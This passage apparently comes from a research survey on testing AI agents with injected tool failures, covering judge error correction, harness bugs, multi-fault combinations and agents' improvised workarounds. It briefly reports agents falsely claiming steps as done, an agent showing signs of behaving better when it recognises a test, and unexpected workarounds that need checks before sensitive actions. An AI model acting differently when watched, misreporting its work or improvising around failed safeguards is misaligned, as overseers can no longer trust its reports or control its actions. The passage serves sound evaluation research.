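A judge can also reward an answer that has no evidence behind it. In 27 of the 450 runs with MCP-Injector's faults, the judge scored task fulfillment fairly high but tool use very low. In 17 of those 27, the agent had called no tools. Similar cases occurred without faults, so this is a general weakness of such judges, but it is especially misleading when testing what agents do when tools fail.

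These studies don't isolate how judges interpret error messages. Lian and colleagues tested a guard model that blocked calls about equally often after faults and denials, which is more direct evidence.

A developer can measure a judge's errors by giving it runs whose outcomes are already known. Let *s* be the share of real protection losses that the judge flags, and *f* the share of sound runs that it flags by mistake. If the judge flags a share *r* of all runs, the true loss rate is approximately

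(*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For example, a judge that catches 95% of losses and wrongly flags 5% of sound runs might flag 6.8% of an agent's runs. The true loss rate would then be (6.8 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 2%, and most of the flagged runs would be sound. The known cases should include some of the agent's own mistakes, because the mix of injected faults differs from the mix of errors agents make themselves (*trajectory-judge*, 2026).

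### Limits of fault injection

Simulated tools can fail differently from real ones. In WAREX, delaying a few scripts on a web page hardly affected agents on live websites, but it did more harm on replicas, which had fewer scripts. *AgentFaultBench* also injects some errors that GitLab would not produce.

The test software can have its own bugs. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes one in ToolMaze. When a model requested several tool calls in one reply, the software ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the conversation, so the other calls appeared to the model to have run. If the model later reported those steps as done, a judge might have blamed it for a false claim that the test had caused. The paper's fix was to truncate each reply after its first tool call.

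An agent may also behave better if it recognizes a test, as GPT-6.2 Astra showed some signs of doing. Realistic errors should make tests harder to spot. Boundary-Bench's restrictions come from the operating system itself, and Kaynar and colleagues made some of their errors real, for instance by removing access to a file. A developer can also compare test results with logs of real faults. If agents lose protection more often after real timeouts than after injected ones, the test makes them look safer than they are.

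Most tests cause one fault at a time, while real outages often affect several components. Zhu and colleagues leave chains of failures to future work. If an agent depends on ten components and each can fail in four ways, there are 40 single faults, 720 pairs and nearly 9.8 million combinations in all, which is too many to test even before considering their timing.

The 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues suggests that testing small combinations of events may expose many failures. In the study, 90% of the failures needed no more than three events, and 98% could occur with only three machines. But some of those events were ordinary, such as starting a service or writing a file, and order mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event. It therefore makes sense to begin with combinations of failures that share a cause, such as an outage of the login system that both the scanner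 and the authorization service need.

Improvised fallbacks are even harder to test because nobody can list them in advance. Jha and colleagues first had a model collect anything in the GPT-5 runs that seemed relevant to safety, including actions that turned out to be harmless. Human experts then sorted these into the 13 types of behavior, and the final grader could still flag behavior that fit none of them. A developer can do the same with a first batch of runs and add each new workaround to the test plan. But testing will miss any unexpected workaround that an agent doesn't happen to try, so the host still needs to check each sensitive action before it takes effect.
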